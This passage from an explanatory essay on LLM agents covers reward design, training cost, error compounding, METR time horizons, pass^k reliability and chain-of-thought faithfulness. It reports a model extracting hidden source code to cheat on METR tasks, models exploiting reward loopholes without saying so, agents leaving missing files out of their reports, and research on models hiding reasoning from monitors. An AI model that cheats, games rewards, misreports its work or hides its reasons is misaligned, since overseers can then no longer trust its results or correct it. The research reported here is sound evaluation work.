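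BlockedUnlockPickup adds one more stage, in which the agent must move a ball out of the way, and no agent solved it with any of the rewards, including the one a person wrote. On LavaGap, the original reward was frequent enough to learn from, and every added reward lowered the success rate.

The jump from 58.3% to 97.6% overstates the benefit of iteration, because the iterative prompt also contained a list of common mistakes that the one-time prompt lacked. When both prompts had the same information, Haiku went from 79.2% to 94.6% on DoorKey, Claude Opus 5 went from 91.1% to 99.9%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro already scored 99.5% on its first try. Across the three models and two puzzles, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The added advice therefore accounts for much of the gain, and a strong model may need only one attempt.

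### What training costs

Training takes far more attempts than prompting. A ReAct agent needs a few worked examples or just an instruction, while GACA's run with the 1.5B model used 16 tasks per update, eight attempts per task and 300 updates, or 38,400 episodes. Each update took about 372 seconds, so the run took 31 hours for one small model in one text game. The credit rules add very little computing time. GraphHCA's calculations took about 0.14 seconds of each update, while playing the episodes took 184 seconds. On tasks that last 12 hours each, like those in EdgeBench, 38,400 attempts would add up to more than 50 years of play. Even with many copies running in parallel, developers have to train on far fewer attempts.

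Training also needs an outcome that a program can check. WebShop has one because its designers listed the attributes each shopper wanted, and the agents in Yin and colleagues' experiments practised on questions with known answers. An agent in a live shop isn't told whether the customer will like what it buys. A prompted agent can still work there, but it may not find out whether it succeeded.

Finally, training builds mistakes in the reward into the weights, where a person can't delete them as they could a bad note. An agent that has learned to check its inventory at every opportunity will keep doing so in every new game until someone notices and retrains it.

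## How reliable are long runs, and can the written reasoning be trusted?

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 20 steps without an error 82% of the time, and 100 steps 37% of the time. At 95% per step, the chances are 36% and less than 1%. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of an error-free run is $p^n$.

This calculation is the usual explanation for why agents fail at long tasks. It assumes that one error ruins the task and that every step carries the same risk, whatever came before. Neither assumption quite holds for real agents, and correcting for this can raise or lower the estimate.

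### Repairs and hard steps

Agents can often repair an error. In the egg run, the wrong guess about the fridge cost two moves and did no other harm. If an agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, its chance of getting through becomes

$$\big(1-(1-p)(1-r)\big)^n$$

With $p$ at 99% and $r$ at 80%, an agent completes 100 steps 82% of the time instead of 37%.

To repair an error, the agent needs some sign that it made one, such as a failed test or the reply "Nothing happens." Rereading its own work is less dependable. Chen and colleagues' survey of long-running agents cites evidence that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without outside information. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that asking a model to reconsider can spoil correct answers. It also describes experiments in which earlier errors raised the rate of later ones in models that didn't think before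 answering, while Qwen3 in thinking mode was still fairly steady at turn 100. Noticing a mistaken early choice doesn't help if the agent can't reverse it.

Errors also cluster, and the effect depends on where they cluster. In all three cases below, the average error rate is 1% per step and the agent repairs none of its errors.

| Where the errors fall | 100-step tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Evenly over all steps and tasks | 37% |
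| Half the tasks never cause an error, and the other half cause one in 2% of steps | 57% |
| Every task has two steps that fail half the time, and the rest are safe | 25% |

If the errors are concentrated in certain tasks, the agent does better than the simple calculation predicts, because the other tasks have fewer errors. If they are concentrated in a few hard steps that every task contains, it does worse. You can therefore infer little about long runs from the average accuracy per step unless you also know how the errors are spread.

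### Do agents have a half-life?

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, has the most data on how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its 50% time horizon, the length of task on which an agent succeeds on 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and ReAct is one of the harnesses METR uses.

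Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple account of these results. Suppose an agent runs a constant risk of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth.

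METR had measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%, a ratio of about a quarter. In March 2026, the month METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, it put the same model at about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio a little closer to Ord's third.

The human results didn't fit a constant risk of failure. About half of METR's human testers succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half. A constant risk would then imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but more than 20% succeeded. Ord suggested that people may be better at fixing failed subtasks, or that the result may just reflect a mix of people with different abilities.

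Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the risk change as the task goes on:

$$S(t) = \exp\big(-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale, and the risk falls over time if $\kappa$ is below 1. Hamilton estimated $\kappa$ at about 0.37 for people, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and below 1 for every model tested. These estimates persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably don't have a constant half-life after all.

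### Why the curve can't settle it

In a footnote to the original essay, Ord raised a problem with inferring a falling risk from such a curve. Half of all tasks might have a half-life of 10 minutes for some agent and the other half 1,000 minutes, with constant risk within each task.

| Task length | Success on the mixture | Prediction from the 10-minute result, assuming one constant risk |
|---|---|---|
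| 10 minutes | 75% | 75% |
| 20 minutes | 62% | 56% |
| 40 minutes | 52% | 31% |
| 80 minutes | 47% | 10% |

The agent seems to become safer with time, but it is only that the treacherous tasks have already claimed their failures. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this. METR fits the curve

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon. When $\beta$ is below 1, a falling, a constant and even a rising risk within each task can all produce exactly the same curve, given a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks. No amount of extra data of this kind would tell them apart.

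Repeated runs of the same task can help. Zhao describes an anonymous paper that used METR's repeated runs to allow for differences in difficulty, and found that risk *rises* within a task. But that result assumes the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps would be in a short one. Zhao tested this assumption with chained arithmetic. The model started from a number, then repeatedly multiplied and added, using numbers from two lists. The first 24 steps of the 48-step version were identical to the 24-step version.

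Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. With gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps. Most of Qwen's drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. When Zhao gave it the long lists but asked for only 24 answers, it did nearly as badly as when it had to give all 48.

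The models did even worse on the last 24 steps. If these had been as easy as the first 24, the chance of getting all 48 right would have been at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. It was about 50 to 63 percentage points lower than that. The models were small, the task was artificial, and they had no tools or feedback to help them correct errors. Even so, the experiment undermines the idea of a fixed accuracy per step, since identical steps became harder in a longer task.

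### How long are the horizons now?

METR (2026) estimated that the horizons of recent models double every 131 days on its current suite of 228 tasks, compared with 165 days on the older suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the model's 80% horizon at only about 70 minutes.

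Much useful work needs better than 80%, and there the figures depend almost entirely on the curve. METR's formula for the horizon at any success rate $p$, which METR (2026) gives in a note on modelling assumptions, is

$$T_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table extrapolates from 12 hours and 70 minutes to the task length at which Opus 4.6 would succeed 99% of the time.

| Assumed curve | Implied 99% horizon |
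|---|---|
| Constant risk, from the 12-hour figure alone | 10 minutes |
| METR's curve, through both figures | 19 seconds |
| Weibull curve, through both figures | 7 seconds |

None of these numbers is reliable. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because it would need many more very short tasks and because broken tasks would distort the result. If one task in a hundred has a test that rejects correct work, even a perfect agent scores only 99%. Ord also calls the 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

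METR also warns that its estimates of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, and only five of its tasks take people that long. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in its ReAct harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Metavert reports that the model's horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. By November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

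The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30, so extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

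Agents look weaker on the work that companies give them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve running trained models (inference). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September's best models with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The ratios Naam gives imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

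That comparison is rough. The 26.7 hours was converted into METR's units from a general capability index, and METR never measured it. Real requests can also be vague or impossible, and if a fifth are impossible, even a perfect agent can't complete more than 80% at any length. But such requests are part of the job, and METR says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

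### Will it work again tomorrow?

A 50% success rate can describe an agent that always solves half its tasks or one that tosses a coin on each. To tell them apart, researchers use pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task $k$ times out of $k$. If task $i$ has success probability $p_i$, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average of } p_i^{\,k} \text{ over the tasks}$$

For the agent that always solves half its tasks, pass^8 is 50%. For the coin-tosser it is 0.4%.

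The measure comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn, Razavi and Narasimhan, 2024), in which an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated user while following a company's rules. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be only about 2%, so the agent handled some requests much more reliably than others.

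METR's data on later models show the same mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and varied on the rest. If it has an even chance on each attempt at that last third, it succeeds on half of all attempts on average, but succeeds six times out of six on only 34% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs had the same outcome in every run, compared with about 60% under their model if the runs were independent.

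Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the same data, which found that requiring four successes in a row shortens an agent's 50% horizon by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4, averaged over models. The factor would be 4 if every task carried the same constant risk of failure per minute, and 1 if the agent either always or never solved any given task.

This is fairly good news for someone who wants to use an agent, since testing it several times on a task shows a lot about whether it will keep working on that task. But it also limits how much retrying helps. Six attempts instead of one would raise GPT-5's success rate on those tasks from half to about two-thirds, and only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt.

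### How reasoning-and-acting loops go wrong

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures of seven multi-agent systems. The table covers the types that can also affect a single agent.

| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Checking the result wrongly, incompletely or not at all | 17% |
| Repeating steps already done | 16% |
| Acting against its own stated reasoning | 13% |
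| Not recognising when to stop | 12% |
| Drifting away from the task | 7% |
| Stopping before finishing the task | 6% |

These are shares of the failures found, not the chance that a run will fail that way, and the models were mostly from 2024. Repetition has been a known weakness of ReAct since the original paper.

Agents can take a long time to drift noticeably from their goals. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals during the run. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra scaffolding, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the context.

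Invented observations are partly a harness problem, because a model that writes a command can go on to write a plausible reply from the environment, as some of the reasoning models of early 2025 did. A harness can prevent this by stopping the model after each command and supplying the real result, but it can't stop the model from misreading that result or misremembering it later. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, distinguish such perception and memory errors from reasoning errors, and point out that an agent's mistakes can spread over many later steps.

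Agents also misreport how the work went. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, made such omissions much rarer. An unmentioned obstacle is worse than an ordinary failure because the user doesn't know to look for it. With a sparse reward, there may be no other signal that the work is incomplete.

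### Does the reasoning show why the agent acted?

The thought before each action in a ReAct trace reads like an explanation, but it can leave out the main reason for the action. This is possible even though thoughts do influence actions, as shown by a failing ReAct run that succeeded after two of its thoughts were edited.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose A on new questions, but their chains of thought gave other reasons for the choice and almost never mentioned the pattern. Biases of this kind reduced accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks.

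Reasoning models do better, but their written reasoning is still far from complete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a note giving the supposed answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, and both mentioned it less often on harder questions. The researchers also trained models in environments where a loophole earned reward without solving the task. The models learned to exploit the loophole in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

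In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind reply that such experiments test the wrong kind of reasoning. A model can use a simple hint without writing out any steps, then write an argument afterwards. When they made the hint hard enough that the model had to work through it in text, the written reasoning revealed that it had used the hint. Models could learn to hide what they were doing, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor.

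This seems right, and it explains why harder questions didn't make the hints more visible, since a hint is as easy to copy on a hard question as on an easy one. But how strongly it applies depends on how much a model can do without writing anything, and that has grown fast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that GPT-6 Astra, without any written reasoning, has a 50% horizon of roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The same project had earlier forecast, from data up to April 2026, that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate is uncertain because the model has nearly exhausted the test, but even its lower end is 8 minutes.

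Most individual steps in an agent's run, such as choosing which file to open or whether to mention that one was missing, don't require written reasoning. A thought written at such a step may be honest, incomplete or irrelevant to the choice. The argument that necessary reasoning is hard to fake applies better to a plan that spans many steps, because the agent has to keep that plan somewhere in its text. Reading a whole run for its plan is therefore more informative than trusting the sentence before any one action.

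Unlike a chatbot, an agent also leaves evidence in its commands and their results. The log shows whether a file was missing, even if no thought or final report mentions it. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs for possible cheating, and people then review the flagged runs.

### What the reasoning costs

Writing out reasoning takes time and money at every step, and the agent may have to reread that text at every later step. Udinmwen reports that the OpenAI researchers who use agents most run up as much as $23,000 a day in agent computing costs. The thought scratchpad accounted for about a third of the ARC-AGI-1 agent's cost.

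More reasoning can also make an agent worse. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored 4,018 agent runs on how much the agent relied on internal reasoning when it could have interacted with the environment. Runs with higher scores succeeded less often, and reasoning models scored higher than others. Choosing the attempt with the lower overthinking score improved success by almost 30% and cut computing costs by 43%. The correlation doesn't show whether agents fail because they overthink or overthink because the task is already going badly. Either way, the score can help choose between attempts without knowing which succeeded.
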